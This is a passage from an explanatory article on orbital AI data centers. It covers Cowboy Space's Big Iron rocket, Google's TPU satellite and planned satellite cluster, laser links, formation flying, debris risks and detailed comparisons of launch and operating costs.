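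Baiju Bhatt, who also co-founded the trading app Robinhood, founded Cowboy Space in 2024 as Aetherflux, a startup that wanted to collect solar power in orbit and send it to the ground. In May 2026 the company announced its new name, its shift toward orbital data centers, and $275 million in new funding. The venture capital firm Index Ventures led the investment, which valued the company at $2 billion.

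The satellite, Reason-1, tests the original idea. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026) describes the satellite as a demonstration of beaming power by laser. In such a system, solar panels power a laser on the satellite, and special solar cells on the ground turn the laser's light back into electricity.

The beam spreads on the way down. The diameter of its central spot on the ground is at least

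spot = 2.44 × wavelength × distance / width of the transmitting lens

Infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer, sent through a lens 10 centimeters wide, spreads to a spot about 12 meters across after 500 kilometers. A lens three times as wide would shrink the spot to 4 meters, but the satellite would have to aim three times as precisely to benefit.

Both conversions waste energy. If the laser turns half its electricity into light and the receiver turns half that light back into electricity, a kilowatt in orbit becomes 250 watts on the ground, before losses to clouds or poor aim. A low satellite can also reach a given receiver for only a few minutes per pass. A chip on the satellite could use the whole kilowatt and send down text. This makes the company's change of plan easy to understand, and the same reasoning led Google's researchers to do the computing in orbit.

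Joseph Yaffe, Cowboy Space's chief operating officer and chief legal officer, told Woodburn that tests of Reason-1 had turned up "zero red flags". His statement implies that the company was in contact with the satellite, but the company is the only source for it. As of 26 October, the company had not tried to beam power from Reason-1, and Yaffe expected a first attempt within weeks.

Cowboy Space's Reason-1 was never a rival for the first AI response. The company plans to run GPUs on its next satellite, Reason-2, in 2027. Customers would include the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which wants to process weather data in space. As with Φ-sat-1, the data would already be in orbit, so processing it there could save radio time without the satellite having to compete on price with a data center on the ground.

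### A rocket stage that becomes a data center

On 26 October, four days before Google announced the haiku, Cowboy Space presented its longer-term plan, an 86-meter rocket called Big Iron whose upper stage would stay in orbit as a data center. Each data center would have about a megawatt of power, roughly a thousand times as much as Google's prototype. Woodburn reports that each would measure 132 by 73 meters when unfolded and carry five racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs.

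Most rockets discard their upper stage, but Cowboy Space wants to reuse its parts. The ammonia propellant would become the coolant, the nitrogen that pressurizes the tanks would unfold the solar wings, and the rocket's skin would become the radiator. Yaffe argued that anyone who launches GPUs on a separate satellite is "paying for that same metal twice".

The argument is sound, but the skin as it stands is probably too small. Radiating a megawatt of heat at 60 °C takes about 1,600 square meters of surface. Woodburn doesn't give the rocket's width, but it has to travel by road, as the 3.7-meter-wide Falcon 9 does. If Big Iron were a cylinder 4 meters wide, its entire outer surface would be only about 1,080 square meters, and most of that would be on the first stage, which doesn't stay in orbit. The skin would have to open out to radiate from both sides, or the satellite would need additional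 radiators.

The weight looks more plausible. Cowboy Space designed the rocket to carry at least 15,000 kilograms to a sun-synchronous orbit, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt for a one-megawatt data center. Turyshev estimates that a complete orbital data center would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, but the 15,000 kilograms may not include the empty upper stage, which would reach orbit anyway and could supply some of the structure.

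So far, the company has tested only the combustion chamber of an engine for this rocket. A team of about 30 people built and tested the chamber in 90 days, which Yaffe described as "almost a year ahead of schedule". The rocket's first flight is planned for 2028, though new rockets are often delayed by years. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) puts the planned flight late in that year.

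The 20,000 data centers would form a constellation called Stampede. The company still needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US satellites' use of radio frequencies. At one megawatt each, the data centers would have a total of 20 gigawatts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that other space companies have applied to launch even more satellites, with Blue Origin seeking 51,600 and SpaceX up to a million.

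### The three satellites compared

The table covers only the satellites already in orbit. A dash means that neither Starcloud nor Woodburn gives the figure.

| | Starcloud-1 | Google's prototype | Reason-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| AI chip | One Nvidia H100 | Four TPUs, one usable at a time | None reported |
| Power | — | Up to 1 kilowatt | — |
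| Model run | Gemma; also trained nanoGPT | Gemma 4 | None reported |
| Longest reported run | — | Limit of 15 or 20 minutes; actual times not published | Not applicable |
| Results published | Replies from Gemma; news of the training run | A haiku | None as of 26 October |

Starcloud has done more with its chip than Google has so far, but Google's satellite is easier to judge because the public knows how little power it has and roughly how long it can compute. Starcloud-1's power can be roughly estimated from its chip, an H100, which draws 350 to 700 watts at full load, depending on the version. The satellite either has at least that much power to spare, runs on a battery for short periods, or slows the chip down.

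Even if one working data center chip made a satellite a data center, as Information Age's headline implies, Starcloud's would have been the first.

### Google's own chip with Google's own model

The new part is the pairing of Google's model with Google's own chip in orbit. According to 新智元, Google's model had already been in space, but on an Nvidia chip. The article also says that the whole chain in orbit, from model to chip, belongs to Google. That is true of the model and the chip, but Planet's standard design provides the body of the satellite.

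A second success is more useful than a first for judging whether data center chips can work in orbit, because the H100 and the TPU have different designs and both have now run a language model there. But two successes are still very few, and are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent by the formula for repeated prompts, applied to satellites. Failures may also have gone unreported, since a company would have had less reason to publicize a chip that never started.

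Owning both the chip and the model should help Google most when something goes wrong. If one of Gemma's calculations produces a wrong number, Google's engineers can trace it through their own software to a particular circuit, then protect that circuit in a later TPU. Starcloud can detect the same kind of fault and work around it in software, but only Nvidia can change the H100's successors. But Starcloud can buy whichever chip works best in orbit, including one from an Nvidia competitor.

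## Linking satellites into a data center

Google's satellite and Starcloud's each computed alone, which limits the size of the models they can run. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 2,000 gigabytes. A Trillium chip has 32 gigabytes of main memory, so the weights alone would fill 63 chips. Training takes about eight times as much memory, or 500 chips, because the chips also store gradients and running averages. A satellite with 48 TPUs, the example used earlier for cooling, could not hold even the weights.

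Engineers therefore split the work over many chips. If several chips share one layer of the model, they must combine their partial answers before the next layer can start. In training, chips also have to average their gradients after every step. For a trillion weights, a common averaging method sends about 32 terabits through each connection. The fastest laser links that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found on the market carry 100 gigabits per second, so they would need more than five minutes to send that much data. A 10-terabit-per-second link would need 3.2 seconds.

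Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aim for about 10 terabits per second on each link. Shared among 48 TPUs, that is about 200 gigabits per second per chip, close to the bandwidth the chips have in Google's data centers.

### Why the satellites would fly so close

Google's illustrative design has 81 satellites at an average altitude of 650 kilometers. They all stay within a kilometer of a central satellite, and the distance between neighbors varies from about 100 to 200 meters.

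The usual explanation for this closeness is laser power. A laser beam that carries data spreads as Cowboy Space's power beam does. A beam of 1.55-micrometer infrared light sent from a 10-centimeter telescope has a radius of at least 95 meters after 5,000 kilometers, so a receiving telescope of the same size catches almost none of it. At twice the distance, the beam covers four times the area, and the receiver gets a quarter of the light.

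In the paper's example, a satellite transmits 5 watts over 5,000 kilometers, and at most 1.6 microwatts reach the receiver. Standard data center optics could send 24 wavelengths through one telescope, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, but the receiver would need about 240 microwatts. Shortening the link to 300 kilometers multiplies the received power by (5,000 / 300)², or 278. This gives about 440 microwatts, enough for all 24 wavelengths and a total of 9.6 terabits per second.

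So if power were the only constraint, the satellites could be 300 kilometers apart. Beals wrote in the 2025 announcement that the satellites had to fly within "kilometers or less", whereas the limit given in the paper is hundreds of kilometers or less. The stronger reasons for flying closer are to reduce delay and to make it possible to use several beams at once.

Below about 5 kilometers, a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope hardly spreads, so the inverse-square rule no longer applies and moving the satellites closer adds little received power. But smaller telescopes are good enough at that range, and several fit into the same opening, each with its own beam. The table shows the effect, with existing commercial links in the first row and links based on the paper's design in the others.

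| Distance | One-way delay | Beams in a 10 cm opening | Total data rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 km | 17 milliseconds | 1 | Up to 0.1 Tbit/s |
| 300 km | 1 millisecond | 1 | 9.6 Tbit/s |
| 1.25 km | 4 microseconds | 4 | 38 Tbit/s |
| 0.32 km | 1 microsecond | 16 | 154 Tbit/s |

Delay matters most when satellites share the layers of one model. If the model has 100 layers and the chips exchange results twice per layer, each token takes 200 exchanges. If the satellites were 300 kilometers apart, light's travel time alone would add 0.2 seconds per token, so the model could generate no more than five tokens per second. At 0.32 kilometers, it would add 0.2 milliseconds.

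The highest data rate in the table probably isn't feasible yet because it would take too much electricity. A 400-gigabit optical module of this type draws roughly 20 watts, so the 24 modules for one beam draw about 480 watts. The example satellite generates 24 kilowatts. One beam to each of four neighbors would use about 1.9 kilowatts of that, but sixteen beams to each would use about 31 kilowatts.

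Fast links don't guarantee a fast network. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) points out that Google's paper gives no details of the cluster's network layout or performance. If the satellites formed a nine-by-nine grid and each connected to its four closest neighbors, only nine links would join one half of the cluster to the other. At 10 terabits per second each, those links would give each of the roughly 1,900 TPUs on one side 46 gigabits per second. Software can work with such a layout, since TPUs in data centers also pass data from neighbor to neighbor, but it would have to keep most of the traffic local.

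A designer could avoid lasers by putting everything on one spacecraft. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes copper connections that carry 800 gigabits per second over half a meter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to data centers too big for any rocket because people or robots would have to assemble them in space, the structure would add weight, and they would be harder to steer away from debris.

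### What the bench test showed

Google's team has tested the optics on the ground. Using off-the-shelf parts and a single pair of transceivers, it sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short path through the air. That is eight times as fast as the best commercial links between satellites and about a twelfth of the 9.6 terabits per second the design calls for.

The result is useful because this kind of equipment normally sends light through glass fiber. Going from 800 gigabits to 9.6 terabits mostly means adding wavelengths, which ground networks do routinely. A link in orbit also requires the satellites to find each other and stay aimed while they move, vibrate, and heat up and cool down, none of which the bench test covered.

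### How to fly in a cluster without burning much fuel

Two satellites take the same time per lap if their orbits are the same size, even if one orbit is slightly more elliptical. Imagine a satellite that is 100 meters below its neighbor at one point and 100 meters above it half a lap later. It moves faster when it is low, so it gets ahead, and slower when it is high, so it falls behind. Seen from the neighbor, it travels around a loop once per lap:

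height = −A × cos(n × t)

lead = 2A × sin(n × t)

Here A is the greatest height difference, n is the satellites' angular speed around the Earth and t is time. The loop is twice as long as it is high, and the satellites don't have to run an engine to follow it. If A is 100 meters, the distance between them varies from 100 to 200 meters, as in Google's design, and their relative speed varies from 11 to 21 centimeters per second. The paper's cluster consists of many such loops in one plane, with the outermost satellite up to 500 meters above or below the center and up to a kilometer ahead or behind.

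But small errors grow quickly. If a satellite flies half a millimeter per second too fast, its orbit becomes about a meter larger. Each lap then takes slightly longer, so the satellite falls behind by 9 meters per lap, or about 140 meters a day.

The Earth's bulge, which keeps the orbit facing the Sun, also disturbs the formation because it pulls on each satellite a little differently. The Google team added the bulge to a numerical simulation of the simple loops and looked for a shape that would hold. Changing the loops' proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 cut the drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for each kilometer from the reference orbit. A satellite at the edge would need to change its speed by no more than 15 meters per second over five years. An ion engine with an exhaust speed of 15 kilometers per second could do this with a kilogram of propellant for a one-ton satellite.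 Bringing the satellite straight down from 650 kilometers at the end of its life would take a much larger change, about 170 meters per second.

This calculation, which the paper calls "simplistic", leaves out the thin air that still exists at this altitude. Akhavan-Tafti (2025), a space scientist at the University of Michigan, warns in *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky*, an article for The Conversation republished by Fortune, that large panels act like sails in this air and that solar activity changes its density unpredictably. The dawn-dusk orbit reduces the problem, because panels that face the Sun are nearly edge-on to the direction of flight for much of the year.

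Differences in drag make the satellites in a cluster shift relative to each other. Suppose air slows one satellite by 6 × 10⁻⁸ meters per second every second, a plausible value at 650 kilometers, and its neighbor by 10 percent less. After a day, they would have shifted by almost 70 meters relative to each other. Correcting this would take a velocity change of only about 0.2 meters per second per year, but the thrusters on all 81 satellites would have to fire repeatedly and on time.

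Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest control software that adjusts planned thruster firings the way machine learning adjusts a neural network's weights. A computer simulates where the firings would take every satellite and scores how far the result is from a good formation. It then works backward through the simulation to find how each firing affected the score, adjusts the plan and repeats. The plan's accuracy depends on its data, and the satellites will drift unexpectedly if the simulation leaves out a force.

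### Debris and a crowded orbit

The satellites in the cluster drift past one another more slowly than a person walks, but debris can cross their path at several kilometers per second. Akhavan-Tafti compares the cluster to 81 cars racing at 17,500 miles per hour, each within braking distance of the next, which exaggerates the danger of the satellites hitting each other.

Sun-synchronous orbit is popular, and Akhavan-Tafti calls it the most congested part of low Earth orbit. It contains many dead satellites and discarded rocket stages (SatNews, 2026). The US Space Force tracks more than 40,000 objects larger than a softball. Akhavan-Tafti writes that these are less than 1 percent of the objects that could destroy a satellite, and that Suncatcher would probably encounter a piece of debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds.

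That last figure probably includes every particle that passes anywhere through the cluster, most of which would miss the satellites. If so, a grain would hit a panel about every 18 minutes, because the satellites, with 89 square meters of panel each, would cover about half a percent of the cluster's area. Satellites can survive many such hits. Solar panels that astronauts brought back from the Hubble Space Telescope had thousands of small craters in them. Larger fragments that radar can't track are a bigger threat, since they can disable a satellite without warning.

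A collision with a large object would be much worse. The 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Kosmos 2251 left thousands of hazardous pieces (Kluger, 2026, *The Looming Risk of Too Many Satellites and Debris in Space*). Akhavan-Tafti fears that one impact could set off a cascade that destroys the whole cluster. If one satellite threw out 1,000 dangerous fragments evenly in all directions, about two in total would immediately hit its eight nearest neighbors, assuming they were 150 to 210 meters away with their full panel area facing the explosion. Losing the entire cluster at once therefore seems unlikely, but the other fragments would stay in similar orbits and come back, and they would also threaten other operators' satellites.

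Operators steer satellites away from objects they can track. According to Akhavan-Tafti, SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers in the first half of 2025, about three per satellite per month. MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded*, a reposted Space.com article, describes a study in which ten per month is the point where operating a satellite may become too complicated to be worthwhile. Maya Harris of MIT, a co-author, told Space.com that operators don't want to use up all their propellant on maneuvers.

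A cluster would have to dodge as a group. If every satellite fires its thrusters to speed up by one centimeter per second, they all shift together and keep their formation. But if one satellite's thruster fails, it would drift about 175 meters relative to the others within one orbit, roughly the distance to its neighbor. The paper mentions that satellites could also swing slightly out of the shared plane, partly for "passive safety", which would give a drifting satellite more room to miss the others.

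Other researchers worry about the total number of satellites from all companies. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, told Space.com in 2023 that "we are operating at the edge of what is safe", according to BBC Science Focus' *A satellite collision catastrophe is now inevitable, experts warn*. Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026) lists Google among the companies adding to the problem and quotes a warning that a million satellites, the number SpaceX has applied for, would be "completely unsafe for collisions". Google's example cluster is far smaller, but a gigawatt of computing would take about 42,000 satellites of 24 kilowatts each, in more than 500 clusters.

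Google does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Its paper lists debris avoidance as a design consideration and says a flight-control model would keep the satellites from colliding, but it does not estimate how often debris would hit the cluster or describe a sensor for spotting small pieces. Google will need both the estimate and the sensor before it launches a full cluster, because a dead satellite at 650 kilometers can stay in orbit for a decade or more, and US rules require operators to remove satellites within five years of the end of a mission.

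### Two satellites in 2027

The next flight would test a cluster of two satellites, the smallest possible. Planet says its satellites for Google will fly "in tandem with high bandwidth cross link communications". Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, reports that they will generate more power than the first satellite and test laser links. The extra power matters because both satellites must run a TPU and lasers at the same time to share a computation.

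Before two satellites can exchange data, each has to locate the other. At 200 meters, the beam is only about 10 centimeters wide. If the other satellite's position is uncertain by up to a meter, there are about 400 beam-sized spots to search, unless the search starts with a wider beam.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that, for a 5-kilometer link, the beam must then stay within a millionth of a radian of its target, or 5 millimeters. Commercial laser terminals already achieve this angular accuracy over thousands of kilometers. At 100 meters, the same 5 millimeters allows an angular error 50 times as large, but the partner satellite moves across the sky faster. On a satellite that keeps one side toward the Earth, the telescope would have to turn by up to 0.12 degrees per second, slightly faster than the minute hand of a clock, without shaking the beam off its target.

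Neither Planet's statement nor Google's 2025 announcement gives the planned distance between the satellites or the data rate. If the satellites follow each other along the same orbit, the direction between them will hardly change, making the test easier than linking satellites in the proposed cluster. A convincing test would transfer several terabits per second while the satellites circle each other, and would count errors and interruptions. Even that wouldn't show whether 81 satellites can hold a formation or route data through one another.

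### Getting data to and from the ground

Lasers between satellites don't speed up the connection to the ground, which has to cross the atmosphere. Clouds block laser light, and turbulent air bends it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider radio sufficient for a pilot project, but they expect a large system to need lasers to reach the ground. They cite NASA's TBIRD mission as the leader, at 200 gigabits per second between low orbit and the ground in 2023. That is a fiftieth of the speed of one planned link between satellites, and it would move about 12 terabytes in an eight-minute pass.

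A cluster is therefore best suited to jobs that need a great deal of computing for each byte they exchange with the ground, such as training on text. At four bytes per token, Gemma 3's 12 trillion training tokens would fill 48 terabytes, which could go up on storage drives with the satellites. The finished weights of a trillion-weight model could come down in 80 seconds at TBIRD's speed. Long reasoning tasks, in which a model computes for hours and returns a few pages, would also be suitable. A cluster would not be suited to generating video for millions of people or searching web pages that change by the minute.

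Processing data that is already in space, as Φ-sat-1 did with its cloudy images, also works with a slow ground link. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists telemetry analysis, link optimization and autonomous planning among the other tasks AI already does on satellites. But a single satellite can handle all of these tasks, so they do little to justify a cluster.

Training is the workload best suited to a slow ground link, but it normally needs the fastest links between satellites. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, loosens that requirement by letting groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange updates. With eight groups and small models, its developers cut communication by a factor of 500. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the method as a way to tolerate network faults, but it could also let satellites fly hundreds of kilometers apart, where a failed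 thruster or the breakup of a neighboring satellite would be much less dangerous. A satellite with 48 TPUs has enough memory to train a model of about 96 billion weights by itself. If it exchanged updates with the others only once every 500 steps, an existing 100-gigabit laser link would need about half a minute each time.

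## What computing in orbit costs

Google has little reason to build a cluster of satellites that can fly in formation and exchange data if the same computing costs less on the ground. Beals told NPR that technical success wouldn't help much if orbital computing was "always going to be too expensive to be practical".

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power with the yearly cost of buying a kilowatt of electricity for a data center on the ground. They conclude that the two could be similar by the mid-2030s if launch prices fall to $200 per kilogram, satellites weigh as little per kilowatt as SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, and each satellite lasts five years. The comparison leaves out other costs, which must also be low enough for orbit to be competitive overall. The team doesn't try to show that they are and says that its estimate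 is not a full economic analysis.

### The price of a launched kilowatt

The team calls its measure the launched power price:

launched power price = (launch price per kg × satellite mass) / (power × lifetime)

The paper's main example is the Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kilograms and lasts about five years. SpaceX hasn't published the satellite's power, so the team estimates 28 kilowatts from the size of its solar panels. At $3,600 per kilogram, the team's figure for today's launch price, launching the satellite costs $2.07 million. It provides 140 kilowatt-years over five years, so the launch cost is about $14,800 per kilowatt-year. (The paper gives $14,700 because it rounds the power later.) At $200 per kilogram, the launch costs $115,000, or about $820 per kilowatt-year ($810 in the paper).

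American data centers pay 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other overhead add 9 to 40 percent to the electricity their computers use. Their power therefore costs between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt of computing per year. Launched power costs 5 to 26 times as much today, but at a launch price of $200 per kilogram it would be near the low end of the ground range.

In his 2025 announcement, Beals said the cost of "launching and operating" a data center in space could become comparable to energy costs on the ground, but the paper's calculation does not include operating costs.

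Starlink is also a favorable example. A OneWeb communications satellite weighs 150 kilograms and generates only 0.8 kilowatts, so its launched power would cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year even at $200 per kilogram. Starlink is the better guide because OneWeb satellites weren't designed to supply much power, but an AI satellite also has to carry servers and radiators for their heat. It needs some power for itself too, and Turyshev assumes it must generate 1.25 kilowatts for each kilowatt of computing.

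The table shows how the launched power price at $200 per kilogram changes with mass and lifetime. The third row uses the reference design from *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an independent cost model that adds up the weight of each part of a 100-megawatt orbital data center. The Starlink row is based on all the power the panels generate, while the other rows are based only on the power available for computing.

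| Satellite | Mass per kW | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's target for its AI satellite | 14 kg | $1,400 | $560 | $280 |
| Starlink v2 mini | 20.5 kg | $2,050 | $820 | $410 |
| Reference design | 41.4 kg | $4,140 | $1,660 | $830 |
| Turyshev's heaviest case | 59 kg | $5,900 | $2,360 | $1,180 |

If the reference design lasts five years, the launch price has to fall to $69 per kilogram to match the cheapest ground power, but only to $362 to match the most expensive. Orbit could therefore become attractive much sooner to developers who face high electricity prices.

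The launch price per kilogram also depends on the orbit. The European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), a think tank in Vienna, assumes in the cost model of its *Data Centres in Space* (2025) that SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry only 70 percent as much to a sun-synchronous orbit as to an ordinary low orbit. If so, a price of $200 per kilogram to low orbit becomes $286 to the sun-synchronous orbit Google wants, and Google's $810 becomes almost $1,160.

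### What a launch costs now

Published figures for current launch prices vary by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. *The $200/kg Threshold* divides SpaceX's advertised prices by each rocket's maximum payload and gets about $3,170 per kilogram for the Falcon 9 and $1,520 for the larger Falcon Heavy. A small customer on a rideshare flight to sun-synchronous orbit pays $7,000 per kilogram. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the investment firm ARK Invest's estimate of about $1,000. The consulting firm Bain & Company uses $600 for the Falcon 9, which may be closer to SpaceX's own cost than to any price available to customers.

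### The learning curve behind $200

In many industries, the price of a product falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find a rate of about 20 percent in SpaceX's history, from the small Falcon 1 to the Falcon Heavy. Their projection is

price = $1,800 × (M / 400)^(log₂ 0.8)

where M is the total mass SpaceX has launched, in metric tons. The starting point is the introduction of the Falcon Heavy, when the total was about 400 tons and the lowest price about $1,800 per kilogram. Ten cuts of 20 percent would bring that price to $193, so reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or about 370,000 tons. With 200 tons on each Starship, this means about 1,800 launches, or 180 a year for a decade. But 200 tons is a target for a future version. The current version is designed for 100 tons, which would double the number of launches.

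Elon Musk said on an earnings call in August 2026 that SpaceX's Falcon rockets carry about 2,500 tons a year, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录*, a Chinese transcript by 瓦砾村夫 (2026). At that pace, launching 370,000 tons would take 148 years. Musk's goal for Starship is more than a million tons a year, and at that rate the launches would take less than five months.

The projection is very sensitive to the learning rate. The team got rates between 18 and 24 percent, depending on the data it used. With the same starting point, a 24 percent rate would require about 100,000 tons and an 18 percent rate about 860,000.

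Recent prices also don't follow the curve. In a single year at 2,500 tons, SpaceX launches more than six times the mass it had launched in total when the Falcon Heavy appeared. According to the curve, that should have brought the price down to about $950, but the Falcon Heavy's advertised price is still $1,520. SpaceX's costs may well have fallen further than its prices, because it has little competition and can keep the difference. Google would benefit only if SpaceX passed the savings on, or if a rival such as Blue Origin forced it to.

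If prices followed the curve exactly, customers would pay about $108 billion to launch the 370,000 tons, an average of $290 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that launches probably won't grow this fast unless companies other than SpaceX launch large satellite constellations, and they suggest AI satellites as one source of demand. But that makes the argument partly circular. At the reference design's weight, 370,000 tons of AI satellites would provide about nine gigawatts of computing, and their owners would have to launch most of them before the price reached $200 per kilogram.

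### Reusing the whole rocket

The team also made an estimate that doesn't rely on the learning curve, by adding up what a Starship flight would cost SpaceX. The total is about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX throws the rocket away, less than $60 if every part flies ten times, and less than $15 if every part flies a hundred times. With ten flights per part, SpaceX could charge less than $250 per kilogram even if 75 percent of the price were profit.

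Forethought, a research organization that works on the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that launches would cost $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reused only the rocket's lower stage ten times and $93 if it reused both stages ten times. Reaching $200 per kilogram therefore depends on reusing the upper stage, which has to survive re-entry from orbit without needing expensive repairs to its heat shield.

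According to *The $200/kg Threshold*, Starship had made 13 test flights by 4 September 2026 but had not routinely delivered commercial payloads or shown that SpaceX could recover and reuse both stages. SpaceX has reused Falcon 9 boosters more than 30 times, which makes reusing both Starship stages plausible. But a Falcon 9 booster never reaches orbital speed, so it faces much less heat on the way down than an upper stage returning from orbit.

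### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest omission is the cost of building the satellite. *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8,000 per kilowatt for everything except the computers. Spread over five years, that is $1,600 a year, nearly as much as the launch, and brings the total for both to about $3,260 a year. The same model puts the building for a ground data center at $10,000 to $14,000 per kilowatt, but the building can last 20 years. With electricity, the ground total is $1,070 to $3,700 per kilowatt per year, ignoring interest. At $200 per kilogram, orbit would cost about as much as an expensive site on the ground. With the higher launch price for sun-synchronous orbit, its total would rise to almost $4,000 and exceed the ground range.

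Even this assumes very cheap satellites. Without the computers, the reference design weighs about 33 kilograms per kilowatt, so a construction budget of $8,000 per kilowatt comes to about $240 per kilogram. If satellites cost as much per kilogram as an airliner, roughly $1,000, building them would add $6,600 per kilowatt per year, more than free launches could save.

Turyshev calculates that launching and building a satellite of 40 kilograms per kilowatt must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to compete with the buildings and electrical equipment of a ground data center. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, $50 to $800 would remain for construction. His limit leaves out the savings on electricity. Including five years of ground power at Google's prices would raise the limit by roughly $70 to $375 per kilogram.

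Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the chips out of their comparison because both kinds of data center need them. That is reasonable, but the chips are the largest cost. Forethought estimates that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or about $5,100 per kilowatt per year over five years. That is more than the highest cost of ground power in Google's range, so even free energy in orbit would lower the total cost by less than half.

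Chips also become outdated within a few years. On the ground, an operator can install new ones and keep the building, power supply and cooling system. In orbit, the operator usually has to discard the solar panels and radiators along with the old chips. Making satellites last ten years would halve the launched power price, as the table shows, but their chips might eventually use several times as much power as new ones for the same work.

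### When nobody can change a chip

Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon told NPR that the cost and complexity of upkeep grow in orbit "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100." He was talking about repairs that a technician on the ground can walk in and make, not the price of the whole data center.

Operators can avoid the cost of such repairs by abandoning broken parts. ESPI reports that replacing a failed satellite is generally cheaper than sending a robot or a crew to fix it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest solution. A repair is then worth paying for only if it costs no more than that capacity.

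Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the computing capacity fails each year, which leaves 62 percent after five years. It estimates that compensating for this takes about 40 percent more launches and non-chip hardware. Operators on the ground also have to replace dead chips, so the extra loss in orbit is mainly the power, cooling and launch capacity that those chips were using. But a minor fault, such as a loose cable that a technician on the ground could fix in a minute, can put a whole tray of working chips out of use in orbit.

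Turyshev uses a formula for how much failures raise the cost of the computing a satellite actually delivers:

cost multiplier = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the yearly failure rate and T is the planned lifetime. Over a five-year life, failures raise the cost of computing by 27 percent if the rate is 10 percent, and by 58 percent if it is 20 percent. He also adds a term for aging technology. If chips on the ground improve by 20 percent a year, the 27 percent increase becomes 93 percent. This adjustment is fair only if the competitor on the ground keeps buying new chips, since those already installed there fall behind too.

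### Ground stations and insurance

A laser link to the ground needs alternative sites because clouds can block it. If each site is clear half the time and the weather at different sites is unrelated, at least one of ten sites in view will be clear 99.9 percent of the time. Turyshev estimates that a site costs $5 million to $50 million. Ten sites would cost $50 to $500 per kilowatt for a one-gigawatt system, but $5,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for a ten-megawatt one. Ground links could be a small expense for a mature system but prohibitively expensive for an early one, unless it rents capacity on someone else's network.

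Turyshev includes insurance in his cost formula without estimating it. A Starship carrying 100 tons of the reference design would hold about 2.4 megawatts of computing, with chips worth some $62 million. The launch would cost $20 million at Google's target price. If one flight in a hundred failed, the expected loss of chips alone would be about $620,000 per flight, or $260 per kilowatt. An operator that launches often could skip the insurance, but it would still bear these losses.

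### What independent studies found

Several groups have compared the full costs of computing in orbit and on the ground. The table gives the orbital cost as a multiple of the ground cost, using each study's own assumptions.

| Study | Launch price per kg | Cost relative to the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESPI, November 2025 | $114 | 1.2 with 10-megawatt units, 2.7 with 150-kilowatt satellites, over five years |
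| Forethought, May 2026 | $250 / $100 / $50 | 1.3 / 0.9 / 0.8, compared with a grid-connected site |
| Boston Consulting Group, August 2026 | $1,500 today, about $500 within a decade | 2.5 to 3 today, about 1.5 within a decade |
| Bain & Company | $600 today | 1.5 today; equal or better possible by the mid-2030s |
| *The $200/kg Threshold*, September 2026 | $50 to $150 | About equal |

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built ESPI's model. They assume that ordinary computer hardware lasts only two years in orbit, a cautious figure given how well Google's chip tolerated its radiation dose. Small satellites compare poorly on cost in their results because each needs its own support systems, which add weight. This counts against Google's design, which relies on many small satellites. Large satellites come close to the cost of computing on the ground, but each would be many times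 larger than any satellite that companies now build for computing.

*Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group study (Elbert, Werlé et al., 2026), estimates that launching a gigawatt of capacity today would cost $30 billion. At $1,500 per kilogram, that implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. The study's forecast for the next decade assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is lighter than SpaceX's own target. If satellites turn out heavier, computing in orbit will cost more than forecast. In the same forecast, it costs 1.8 times as much as computing on the ground if 30 percent of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10 percent fail. In a more optimistic case, with a fully successful Starship and 5 percent failures, it costs 1.1 times as much.

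Forethought's estimate is the most favorable to orbit, but its result at $100 per kilogram also requires servers 17 percent lighter than those on the ground. Bain likewise thinks launch has to cost $50 to $100 per kilogram. Google's $200 per kilogram therefore looks like the price at which launch costs no longer rule out computing in orbit, and the price would probably have to fall to about half that for orbit to compete widely.

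A faster start could justify a higher price. *The $200/kg Threshold* cites average waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in London, Frankfurt and several other European cities. According to TechRadar, SpaceX's finance chief told investors that new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year at current rental rates. If so, a company might pay double to start several years earlier. But orbit also has to compete with sites on the ground that avoid the queue by generating their own power. Forethought estimates that a site with solar panels and gas turbines would cost $36.8 billion per gigawatt over five years, slightly less than the $37.6 billion for a site on the grid.

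### Four forecasts about different things

Executives at Google and SpaceX seem to contradict each other about orbital data centers, partly because they are answering different questions.

| Who | Forecast | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
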